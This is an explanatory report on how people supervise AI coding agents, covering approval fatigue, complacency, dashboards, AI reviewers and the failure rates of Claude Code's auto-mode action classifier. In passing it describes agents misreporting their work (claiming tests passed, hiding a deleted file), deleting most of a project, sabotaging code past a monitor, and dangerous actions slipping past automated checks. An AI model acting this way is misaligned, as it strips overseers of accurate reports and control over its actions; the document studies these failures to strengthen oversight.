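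AI advice can also change how readily people flag a problem. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists with AI support spent 13 seconds on an examination instead of 21. Their specificity rose by 28 per cent, but the share of cancers they flagged fell by 7 per cent. The images included far more cancers than real screening does, so the exact figures may not apply there. A supervisor's nearest equivalent to such advice is an agent's own report that its work is finished and the tests pass.

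### Planted faults, breaks and second readers

In most tests of remedies, people search a series of similar images for a kind of target they already know. A code reviewer often doesn't know what the fault will look like, and may have to read other files or run the program to find it. This variety might keep code reviewers more alert than image readers, but a hurried reviewer may never understand the code well enough to recognise the fault. Approving an agent's commands one at a time is closer to the image tasks.

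Planting test cases in the queue makes faults appear more often. Of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, the only one that increased detection was inserting short periods when targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, as would happen if people had become more willing to report a target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that planted cases can reduce the tendency to miss rare targets, while *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found them no better than having two people screen each case.

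For code, planted faults may be more useful as a measurement. Ordinary review doesn't reveal how many faults the reviewer missed, but a manager who plants five a week will have 50 after ten weeks. The careful reviewer should catch about 40 of them, and a reviewer with a 50 per cent catch rate should catch about 25. The manager must keep planted faults out of the released software.

The case for breaks rests more on comfort than on proven gains in accuracy. In *Take a break*, 45 people each read 40 three-dimensional breast scans, some with a break and some without. Both groups found a median of 94.7 per cent of the cancers. Detection in the group without a break fell from 100 per cent in the first 20 cases to 90 per cent in the last 20, but that drop could easily have been due to chance.

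A second reader helps only if the two people miss different faults. In British breast screening, two specialists examine each case separately, and a third reader or a group usually settles disagreements. Suppose two code reviewers worked the same way, each spending three minutes and independently catching half of the faults. Together they would miss a quarter, or 2.5 of the ten faults. One person who spent the full six minutes and caught 80 per cent would miss two. The pair would probably do worse than this, because subtle faults are likely to fool both hurried readers.

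## Does careful review wear away as trust and volume grow?

A reviewer can also miss more faults without being in a hurry. After months of good results from an agent, a supervisor who still has six minutes for each change may spend only two reading it. This decline in care comes from trust and repetition, so it persists even when the queue is short, whereas haste comes from a full queue and should end once the queue clears. The decline develops over weeks or months, while the vigilance decrement sets in within a single session.

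Reading less is sometimes the right choice. The careful reviewer in the earlier example spends six minutes on each change and catches 80 per cent of the faulty ones. Suppose a fault that gets through takes three hours to repair. If 5 per cent of changes are faulty, each review saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 180 = 7.2 minutes of repairs, slightly more than it takes. If a better agent lowers the faulty share to 1 per cent, a review saves only 1.4 minutes, and the supervisor would do better to skip most of them. But if a fault would take 100 hours to repair, as a fault in a database move might, each review still saves 48 minutes. Whether a supervisor checks too little therefore depends on the agents' real error rate, which supervisors mostly learn by checking.

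### Complacency, bias and lost practice

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. According to Wickens, Clegg and colleagues in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, when a system first fails after a run of correct results, wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency.

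A coding agent may report that all the tests passed when the log on the screen lists a failure. A supervisor who believes the report despite the log shows automation bias. The agent may also delete a settings file and leave that out of its summary. If the supervisor misses the deletion because they never open the list of changed files, they show complacency.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and bias and explained both in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone supervising a fleet of agents works under these conditions all day, planning one agent's work while the others run. Volume can therefore encourage complacency even when no deadline is near.

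In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described a related problem in industrial plants. Engineers automated what they could and left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which could expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. An operator who rarely runs the process gets out of practice and loses track of its state, but still has to take over when something unusual happens. Reliable automation makes this worse because the operator gets to practice less often. If agents wrote all of Amelia's retry code for a year, she would still get the questions they couldn't settle, but would have less recent experience of how such code goes wrong.

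A complacent supervisor could find the fault but isn't looking for it. One who is out of practice may look carefully and still not recognise it, so a reminder to pay attention wouldn't help.

### Prompts that people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the most familiar way that careful review wears away among programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that Claude Code's default at the time, which was to ask users to approve commands and file changes, led to this fatigue.

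Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

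These are self-reports, and the researchers think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher. They also cite eye-tracking research that found that reviewers read code differently from how they intended to.

Many respondents were selective rather than careless. About 77 per cent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64 per cent said they did the same for unexpected requests. Someone with justified trust would behave this way. But a person has to read a request to see that it is unexpected, so people who approve by default can't count on noticing which requests need more care.

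Usage figures from Claude Code show a similar contrast. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many people click reflexively, though it published the figure while promoting an automated check. That check has replaced most prompts by default in new sessions on several paid plans since 14 August 2026. The rejected plans suggest that users still have the habit of objecting. However, a plan offers more to disagree with than a routine command, so the gap doesn't show how many prompts deserved a refusal. When Anthropic planted a dangerous command among ordinary prompts, most testers approved it, and those who had already answered many prompts were more likely to do so.

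Plans and prompts also reveal different mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command, while someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A tool that learned from a tired supervisor's approvals could start automatically allowing actions that the supervisor had never considered.

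### Has oversight faded or moved?

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, experienced users chose full automatic approval more often than new users (over 40 per cent of sessions against about 20) but also interrupted more often (about 9 per cent of turns against 5). Experienced users may be supervising less because they tire of prompts, switch them off and stop examining what the agent does. Or they may be supervising differently, watching the run and intervening when it goes wrong instead of approving each step. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation and argues that overseers mainly need to be in a position to intervene when it matters.

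The rise in interruptions is the main evidence that people are still watching, but many interruptions aren't corrections. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14 per cent the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to add context or correct something in about 3 per cent of turns.

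Interruptions may also replace refusals at permission prompts. Suppose a turn contains four prompts and users refuse 3 per cent of them, the overall rate in Claude Code. About 11 per cent of turns would then include a refusal (1 − 0.97⁴). Without prompts, those refusals disappear, and four more interruptions per hundred turns wouldn't make up for them. If Anthropic doesn't count refusals as interruptions, people could therefore object less often overall while interrupting more.

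The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day, which most newcomers never do. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action.

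Figures for Anthropic's own staff are more consistent with justified trust. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so a task could be counted as a success if both Claude and the user missed a mistake in it.

Oversight has probably declined for some users and shifted for others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 per cent of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents at work, and 40 per cent said they let agents run with little active monitoring, so at least some did both. Even a supervisor who keeps watching and divides close attention equally among five agents leaves each one unwatched at least 80 per cent of the time.

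### When review played a part in lost files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. In 158, an agent had caused confirmed harm, such as deleting a project or leaking a password. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness not shown to cause damage.

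The researchers found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information. Six reports involved both problems. Failures of the AI model contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the software that carries out its commands contributed to 218.

The 31 uninformative prompts show that reading requests carefully is not always enough. A request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, and the supervisor can't tell from the request what that code would do.

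The 80 cases of automatic approval are closer to an erosion of careful review, although many of the users may have chosen it deliberately. Zhong and colleagues think people accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts in a session. People can also lose protection by leaving an exception in place after they no longer need it. One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

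These counts don't show how much harm careful review would have prevented, because people rarely publish reports about disasters they stopped. Automatic approval played a part in 28 per cent of the reports. Claude Code users chose it in 20 to 40 per cent of sessions, so it doesn't look unusually common when things go wrong. The comparison is rough, since only a third of the reports concern Claude Code and some describe attacks that researchers staged.

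Checking afterwards would have come too late for many users. In reports that made the outcome clear, 40 per cent of the harm was permanent. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but about one in ten found out later, when the agent's mistake might already have affected other work.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that agents' design contributes to this. The user must judge whether each step is safe and refuse it if it isn't, but also wants the agent's result and so benefits from approving. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can study them, so people approve them quickly. As people do less of the work and thinking, they lose the skill and the grasp of the situation that oversight requires, which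 leaves them badly prepared for rare failures, much as Bainbridge feared.

Training could make this worse, because developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour that kind of output, and users will then review it even less carefully.

Only some of this argument rests on evidence about agents:

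| Step in the argument | Where the main evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| People approve requests without examining them | Agents |
| Reviewers rely on shortcuts | Agents, chatbots and earlier decision aids |
| People who only watch lose track of the system | Older automation |
| Skills fade with use | Medical AI and chatbots |
| Training on approvals weakens oversight further | Inference, partly from chatbots |

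The evidence on people using agents is mostly about attention. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed developers who used agents, and found that they assumed an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but one round of interviews can't show whether the same developers used to be more careful.

Evidence from older automation gives reasonable support for the loss of awareness, because there too a person watches a system that rarely needs help and then has to understand it quickly. In the maze experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, people were slower to notice that a robot had stopped if it could follow waypoints by itself.

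The evidence on skill applies less directly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists who had worked with AI during colonoscopies, and Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) reported weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither group was supervising agents, and brain connectivity isn't a measure of judgement. Developers who read an agent's code closely also practise part of the skill that review requires. These studies make it plausible that developers who stop reading code will get worse at judging it, but they provide little evidence about those who keep reading.

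Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as a possibility. They cite research in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them, but they cite no case of an agent becoming easier to approve because its overseers were tired.

Critics might say that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a long plan. That makes adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Users who inspect deletion requests closely and approve harmless requests with little checking may already be adapting.

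Another objection is that agents will need less oversight as they become better aligned with what users want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown that alignment will remove the need for oversight, and that perfect agents aren't realistic. But checking less can make sense even when agents are imperfect, as in the earlier example, where an error rate of 1 per cent was low enough to skip most routine reviews.

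The evidence presented doesn't include a test of how well the same supervisors find faults before and after months of working with agents, so the claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at it is plausible but unproven.

### Telling erosion from justified trust

When a supervisor sends back fewer changes, the agents may have improved or the supervisor may be reading less. Suppose a supervisor used to catch eight of ten faulty changes each week and now catches three. One fault gets through if the agents have improved and only four changes are faulty, but seven get through if ten are still faulty. The supervisor sees the same count in both cases, and may take the drop as a reason to trust the agents more and check even less.

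A manager can distinguish justified trust from declining care by planting faults of similar difficulty each month and tracking how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer whose trust is justified should keep catching about the same share of the faults that matter. A low catch rate alone doesn't show that care has declined, because the reviewer may never have been careful. Small changes are also hard to detect. With 50 planted faults in each period, a fall from 40 caught to 35 could easily be chance, while a fall from 40 to 30 probably isn't.

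Review time is more informative when a manager compares it with the risk of each change. Suppose 80 per cent of changes are routine and take five minutes each to review, while the rest are risky and take ten, for an average of six. A reviewer who comes to trust the agents on routine work might cut those reviews to two minutes and take 12 over each risky change. Another might cut every review by a third. Both reviewers now average four minutes, but only the first has shifted attention to the risky changes. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest checking whether review time rises with the complexity of the agent's work, and whether it falls while approval rates stay the same.

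Changes that developers accept but later undo or repair help to show which faults got past review. The share of such changes should fall if the agents have improved, and rise if review has weakened and the agents are no better, though perhaps only months later. The slight fall in the share of reverts at the company that doubled its output is therefore only mild evidence that review there has not seriously weakened.

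Other measures could show how well a supervisor responds after noticing a problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring not only detection and time but also the quality of interventions, mental load and how well people recover from errors. A supervisor who spots a bad change but sends back a vague correction may get another bad change.

Measuring reviewers also has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers may then try to look good on the measure. For example, someone who knows that a manager is timing reviews can leave a change open on the screen without reading it.

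## Can better tools and working rules raise the number?

In the most direct experiment so far, a purpose-built tool called ParallelPilot helped developers run about one more agent at once, but the experiment didn't measure whether the extra work was correct. Long and colleagues designed the tool around problems developers described in their interviews. In August 2026, they had 16 developers work on one project with it and on another without it.

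### How ParallelPilot works

ParallelPilot runs alongside a developer's usual coding tools and consists of a planning interface, a logger and a dashboard.

In the planning interface, the developer pastes in tickets and attaches the code. A language model looks for tickets that would change the same file or that depend on another ticket's result. It proposes a schedule that divides the work among agents (three by default), and the developer can rearrange it. Each agent gets its own copy of the code, so agents can't overwrite one another's changes while they run.

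The logger keeps three versions of each session: the full record, a medium-length account of decisions and progress, and a one-line summary. A developer who returns to a session can start with the summary and read further only where necessary. The agent doesn't have to stop to write a recap.

The dashboard helps the developer triage, or decide which agent to deal with first. It shows a card for each ticket and refreshes about every two and a half seconds. A language model checks the logs for long silences, errors and questions, any of which makes the card blink. It also checks for reports of finished work, and when it finds one, the dashboard asks the developer to check the result before marking the ticket as done.

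### More tickets in less time

Each developer had up to 20 minutes per project. One project was an almost empty dating app and the other a half-built shopping app. Each project had six tickets: two changed the same file, two had to be done in order, and two were independent. Half of the developers used ParallelPilot first, and the researchers varied which project it was used on. In the other condition, developers had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and could open as many sessions as they liked.

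Long and colleagues don't give confidence intervals for the main results, so the last column shows approximate intervals calculated from the p-values of their paired tests. For tracking, switching and noticing, the paper reports the p-values only as "below 0.001", so the column shows the widest intervals consistent with that.

| Average per developer | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot | Approximate 95% interval for the difference |
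|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 | 0.3 to 2.7 more |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.28 more |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | 0.4 to 1.5 more |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 | 0.9 to 2.9 lower |
| Disruption from switching (1–7) | 4.50 | 2.69 | 0.9 to 2.8 lower |
| Noticing when agents finish, stall or need input (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | 1.2 to 3.9 higher |
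| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | 0.6 lower to 1.3 higher |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | 0.6 lower to 0.9 higher |

Developers completed 36 per cent more tickets in 16 per cent less time, which raised tickets completed per minute by 63 per cent. Only 16 people took part, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 25 to 100 per cent.

The extra agent is harder to interpret because ParallelPilot suggested three agents by default, and no more than four of the tickets could run at once without a conflict. The average peak of 3.25 may therefore reflect the suggested plan rather than how many agents people could have handled. Nearly everyone in the experiment was also fairly new to working this way, while the experienced developers in the interviews usually ran three sessions with ordinary tools. The tool may have brought beginners up to the number that experienced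 users already manage.

Planning seems to have contributed more to output than monitoring did. Developers whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most also tended to gain most in tickets per minute. Those whose ratings of monitoring improved most felt more efficient, but the improvement showed no significant link to the number of tickets they completed. These correlations are exploratory, and the experiment didn't test the tool's parts separately.

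Developers may be able to get some of the benefit without the tool. Before using ParallelPilot, they watched a five-minute video about it and the working practices behind it. Six of the eight who used it first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, for example by asking Copilot which tickets would change the same file. That would have made the measured benefit smaller. The researchers found no significant difference in survey ratings between first and second sessions, but they did not check for differences in tickets completed or time taken.

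The experiment also left out much of the work that limits how many agents one person can supervise. Developers didn't have to review or merge the code. If each review took five minutes, reviewing six tickets would have taken 30 minutes, longer than the whole session. Merging could also have revealed conflicts between the agents' separate copies of the code. The researchers compared recordings with the code to confirm that each completed ticket matched a real change, but they didn't systematically test the code's quality.

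### Knowing where to look and knowing what is right

With ParallelPilot, developers noticed much more reliably when an agent needed them, but they reported no significant gain in control or in success at redirecting agents. The intervals include a moderate improvement, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect on control. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made results easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose their ordinary tools.

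A dashboard can detect a question, an error or a long silence because each shows up in the log. An agent that has misunderstood its ticket may show none of these signs and be marked green on the dashboard. To find the mistake, the developer has to know what the ticket required and compare that with the code.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people catch faults in code when they work with one agent at a time. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed them despite containing a fault. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. People readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code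 met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

A warning about one agent may briefly make people more careful with the next. People caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups are small, but if the pattern holds, this alertness would soon fade in a fleet where most results are sound.

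People may also ignore a warning they have seen. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor flagged the malicious code, 56 per cent accepted it.

A status display may even leave supervisors knowing less of what they need to review the agents' work. Two developers said that checking sessions by hand had helped them remember what each agent was doing. Another described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". If many supervisors respond this way, a tool that helps one person run five agents could also make it harder for that person to correct them.

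### Displays that show more than status

Some displays show what agents have decided as well as whether they are running. The side chat tested by Pu and colleagues listed choices the agent had made that the user's instructions hadn't covered, such as the formula for how many dishes a potluck needs. Six of the 16 participants used it to discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. Showing decisions comes closer to helping people judge the work, but the chat raised mental demand, whereas ParallelPilot reduced the effort of tracking. With a display that shows decisions, a supervisor might manage fewer agents but understand each one better.

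Other designs try to offer both an overview and details. *AgentGUI* (2026) shows a fleet of agents as workers at desks in a cartoon office, and the user can open any desk to see a live list of events, a timeline and the commands the agent is running. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes layered displays that connect agents' work to the user's goals and show where agents conflict. Zhou considered oversight of several agents underexplored because most earlier research had focused on the technical side of coordinating them.

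These tools are hard to compare because researchers measured different things. Long and colleagues counted tickets and agents, Pu and colleagues measured time spent in other browser tabs and how scattered people felt, and Dissanayake and colleagues counted faults found. Researchers could find out whether a tool raises the number of agents a person can supervise *well* by planting faults in the work of several agents and counting how many of those faults people catch with each display.

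### Rules for starting work

Developers also follow working rules to cope with a known limit. Most of these rules reduce the attention each agent needs or keep the fleet from growing too large, rather than increasing what a supervisor can do. None of these studies tested any of the rules separately on people supervising several agents.

**Giving agents independent tasks** leaves the supervisor less to reconcile, because agents on separate parts of the code don't wait for one another or make conflicting changes. Eleven of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed divided their work this way. The researchers also cite a test in which better detection of dependencies raised agents' pass rate by 14 per cent and made them about twice as fast, though it didn't measure the load on a supervisor. ParallelPilot included a rule to keep tasks independent, and developers using it reported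 less overlap between agents, but the difference was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

**Capping the number of open sessions** limits how many results can wait at once, much as air traffic managers hold flights on the ground. In the earlier example with varying run and review times, a cap of five agents instead of eight would reduce output by about a sixth and cut each result's wait from 16 minutes to six. The cap has to include sessions waiting for an answer or a review. Otherwise, the supervisor could keep starting new agents while finished work piled up. The calculation supports the rule, but the only evidence from practice is developers' accounts. One developer interviewed kept to a single screen to "keep track".

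**Starting nothing new while reviews are waiting** ties the pace of new work to the pace of review. In the earlier example, a supervisor who received 15 results an hour but could review only 12 ended an eight-hour day with 24 waiting. Under this rule, the supervisor reviews just as many but ends the day with about 24 tickets that no agent has started. Those tickets can't conflict with newer code, and the supervisor can still reword or drop them. ParallelPilot applied a version of this rule by holding the next ticket in a window until the developer confirmed the previous one. But the rule doesn't slow new work if the developer confirms results without reading them.

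**A supervisor can run one demanding task beside several light ones**, keeping the demanding task in mind and turning to others that need little background knowledge. If the demanding session takes half of the supervisor's time and each light one takes 10 per cent, the supervisor can run six sessions, compared with two if both were demanding. The count rises because the added sessions are easier, while the supervisor's capacity stays the same. This rule rests on practitioners' reports. Developers in the interviews commonly chose a main task to follow closely and checked the rest later.

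**Writing acceptance tests in advance can shorten review.** An acceptance test specifies what a result must do to be accepted. The agent can check its own work against the test, and the supervisor decides what counts as correct before seeing a plausible answer. But tests take time to write. In the 20-and-5-minute example, tests that take one minute to write and cut the review to two minutes raise the fan-out from five to 7.7. If they take five minutes to write, the fan-out falls to 3.9, unless the supervisor can reuse them.

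The ParallelPilot experiment couldn't test this rule because its tickets had completion criteria in both conditions. The main danger, shown by the hidden faults in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, is that people may treat a passed test as proof of things it never checked. People also revise their standards once they see a result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that users' criteria for a correct answer were subjective and changed. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a study of an interface for supervising agents, one participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes, a result that a strict test would have rejected, and decided that five was "probably good enough".

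### When an agent should ask

Agents take up less of a supervisor's attention if they interrupt only when it is worthwhile. *A2H* (2026) proposes that an agent contact a person when its confidence falls below a set level, when an action can't be undone, or when it is stuck in a loop or has used up its allowed steps. These triggers are simple to apply, but an agent that confidently misreads its task wouldn't set off the first one. The triggers also don't depend on how many other agents are waiting.

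*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses what happens when several agents share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can search existing records for that information or do work that doesn't require it. It can also submit a question and carry on while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the combined penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

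Repeated searching soon stops being worthwhile. If *p* is the chance that the records contain the answer and *α* is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, the chance of success after *k* failed searches is:

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*]

With *p* at 30 per cent and *α* at 80 per cent, the first search succeeds 24 per cent of the time. If it fails, a second has only a 6 per cent chance of succeeding, because the answer probably isn't in the records.

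Whether even the first search is worthwhile depends on the other agents. In one test, four AI agents chose suppliers while a script played the person, who was available in a quarter of the periods. Searching cost so much that an agent considering only its own task would never search. But a successful search frees the person to help another agent sooner. The researchers' policy takes this into account by estimating how much each pair of tasks delays the other. Under it, the agents asked 3.0 questions per batch instead of four, and made 3.6 searches. Costs fell by 11 per cent on average, though the saving varied greatly across the ten batches.

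In a larger set of simulations, the policy's average cost was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three simple rules. The cost of always asking without searching was 6 per cent higher than that of the best possible policy when the person was always available, but 60 per cent higher when the person was available a quarter of the time. Coordinating questions therefore matters most when the supervisor is busy. No real person took part in these tests, and every answer was correct, so the reductions may not carry over to practice.

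Wang and colleagues recommend that agents keep working after they ask a question, and withdraw it if they find the answer themselves. Amelia's retry agent stopped as soon as it asked about failed records, but it could perhaps have worked on something else until she replied.

Batched notifications let an agent ask a question early without interrupting its supervisor, because software holds the question until the supervisor finishes the current task. If a question arrives halfway through a five-minute review, the agent waits two and a half minutes, or not at all if it has other work. The supervisor also avoids having to return to a half-read change, which took three minutes in the earlier example. Urgent questions, such as one about a command that is about to delete live data, still need to reach the supervisor immediately.

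The evidence for batching comes mainly from research on ordinary notifications. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes systems that weigh a message's urgency against the disruption it would cause. It also describes experiments by Iqbal and Bailey showing that the timing of interruptions matters. Wang and colleagues' model doesn't let the person answer several questions in one sitting, so it can't show how much batching would help someone with several agents.

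## Can other agents or spot checks take over part of the review?

A supervisor can leave some of the checking to automatic tests, a second agent or a program that screens actions, or can check only a sample of the work, but each method misses different mistakes. Tests miss whatever nobody thought to test. A reviewing agent may miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. A screening program may allow a dangerous command because it resembles something the user asked for, and sampling leaves most of the work unread.

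### Layered supervision

In August 2026, Stolze and Strässle named the way their five interviewees combined such checks "layered supervision". Written guidance, such as specifications and files of standing instructions, steers an agent before it writes anything. Automatic checks then run on what it produces, including tests and linting, in which a program scans the code for patterns the team has forbidden. People judge what is left, such as whether a design will be easy to maintain. If an agent ignores a written instruction, a failed automatic check can still block the change.

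The researchers describe four ways teams did this. When reviewers kept raising the same objection, a team turned it into a linting rule. Teams planned more before any code existed, and one software architect estimated that refining specifications took two-thirds of the time. On that architect's team, three agents proposed plans and another ranked them, partly to detect when an agent had "completely drifted". Some teams reviewed architecture plans and diagrams instead of every line of code.

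These patterns don't all save attention. A linting rule takes effort to set up once and then checks every later change with almost no further effort, whereas planning mostly moves the supervisor's effort to an earlier stage. Passing tests and following rules is also little evidence that anyone understands the code. One interviewee described results as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". In another interviewee's project, AI-generated changes built up for months without enough review, and the team had to discard and rewrite a substantial feature.

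The study is better evidence of what teams do than of how well it works, because the researchers didn't count the faults that got through. One of the five interviewees also became a co-author, though only after the lead researcher had settled the themes. The architect thought his team's methods probably wouldn't transfer to old, inconsistent code. The methods also weren't widespread in late 2025. Of the 50 computer science alumni the researchers surveyed then, 13 used files of standing instructions and 6 used structured sequences of prompts.

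### A second agent as reviewer

A reviewing agent can read every change, including those no person has time to read. At the company that doubled its output, AI tools came to review about 84 per cent of pull requests. How much this helps a supervisor depends on how many faults the AI reviewer catches and which ones.

In the earlier example, ten of the week's 200 changes were faulty, and a careful person spent six minutes on each change while a hurried one spent three. Suppose an AI reviewer catches seven of the ten faulty changes before a person looks.

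| Who checks | Faults that escape, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Careful person alone | 2 |
| Hurried person alone | 5 |
| AI reviewer alone | 3 |
| AI reviewer, then a person who catches half of the rest | 1.5 |
| AI reviewer, then a person who relaxes and catches a fifth of the rest | 2.4 |
| AI reviewer, then a person with the same blind spots | 3 |

With the AI reviewer's help, the hurried person takes about half as long as the careful person does alone and lets fewer faults through. But if the hurried person checks less carefully because the AI has already checked everything, more faults get through than when the careful person works alone. False alarms also take time, because if the AI objects to 19 of the 190 sound changes, someone has to separate those objections from the seven valid ones.

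The figure of 1.5 assumes that the person is as likely to catch a fault the AI missed as any other fault. Suppose the person, working alone, would catch five of the ten faults. If all five are among the seven that the AI catches, the person adds nothing and three escape. If the five include all three that the AI missed, none escape. So we can't predict how well the person and the AI do together just from how well each does alone.

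The same applies to a second AI reviewer. If it also catches seven faults in ten, an average of 0.9 in ten escape when its misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, but three escape when it misses the same faults. Agents built on the same model may well misread an unclear ticket in the same way. When Amelia's ticket doesn't say whether one failed record should stop the import, a reviewing agent may find the first agent's guess reasonable. If the first agent also wrote the tests, those tests may just confirm its guess.

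### Letting routine actions through

A program can also approve routine actions and pass only the doubtful ones to the user. The simplest version is a list of commands that the user always allows, but such lists are often too broad. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed programs that run scripts in languages such as Python. Anthropic considers this practically the same as allowing any command, because a script can do almost anything.

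Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI model to review actions instead of relying only on a list. Anthropic built it after finding that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, which suggested approval fatigue. It lets an agent read files and edit those in its own project without further checks. A fast filter screens most other actions, and a slower stage rechecks any that it flags as possibly dangerous. If the slower stage also classifies an action as dangerous, it blocks the action and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

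The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

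The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. It could also be higher than the measured rate, because Anthropic collected cases that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged later, which left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

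In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that risky actions may also get through when the model has too little information about the user's systems.

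These misses fit an objection by Wang, Li and Tian (2026) in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They argue that requests are often too vague for any model to work out what the user would permit, because only the user has the missing information. They also warn that text that misleads an agent could mislead the model checking it. Anthropic hides some of that text from the checking model, which addresses the risk of misleading text but not the vagueness of requests. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked people to approve actions, and they found none that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, though auto mode now makes many of those decisions without asking anyone.

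For many users, though, the alternative is a tired person clicking "approve". When Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, the testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The study tested only commands, so it doesn't show how well an AI reviewer finds faults in code.

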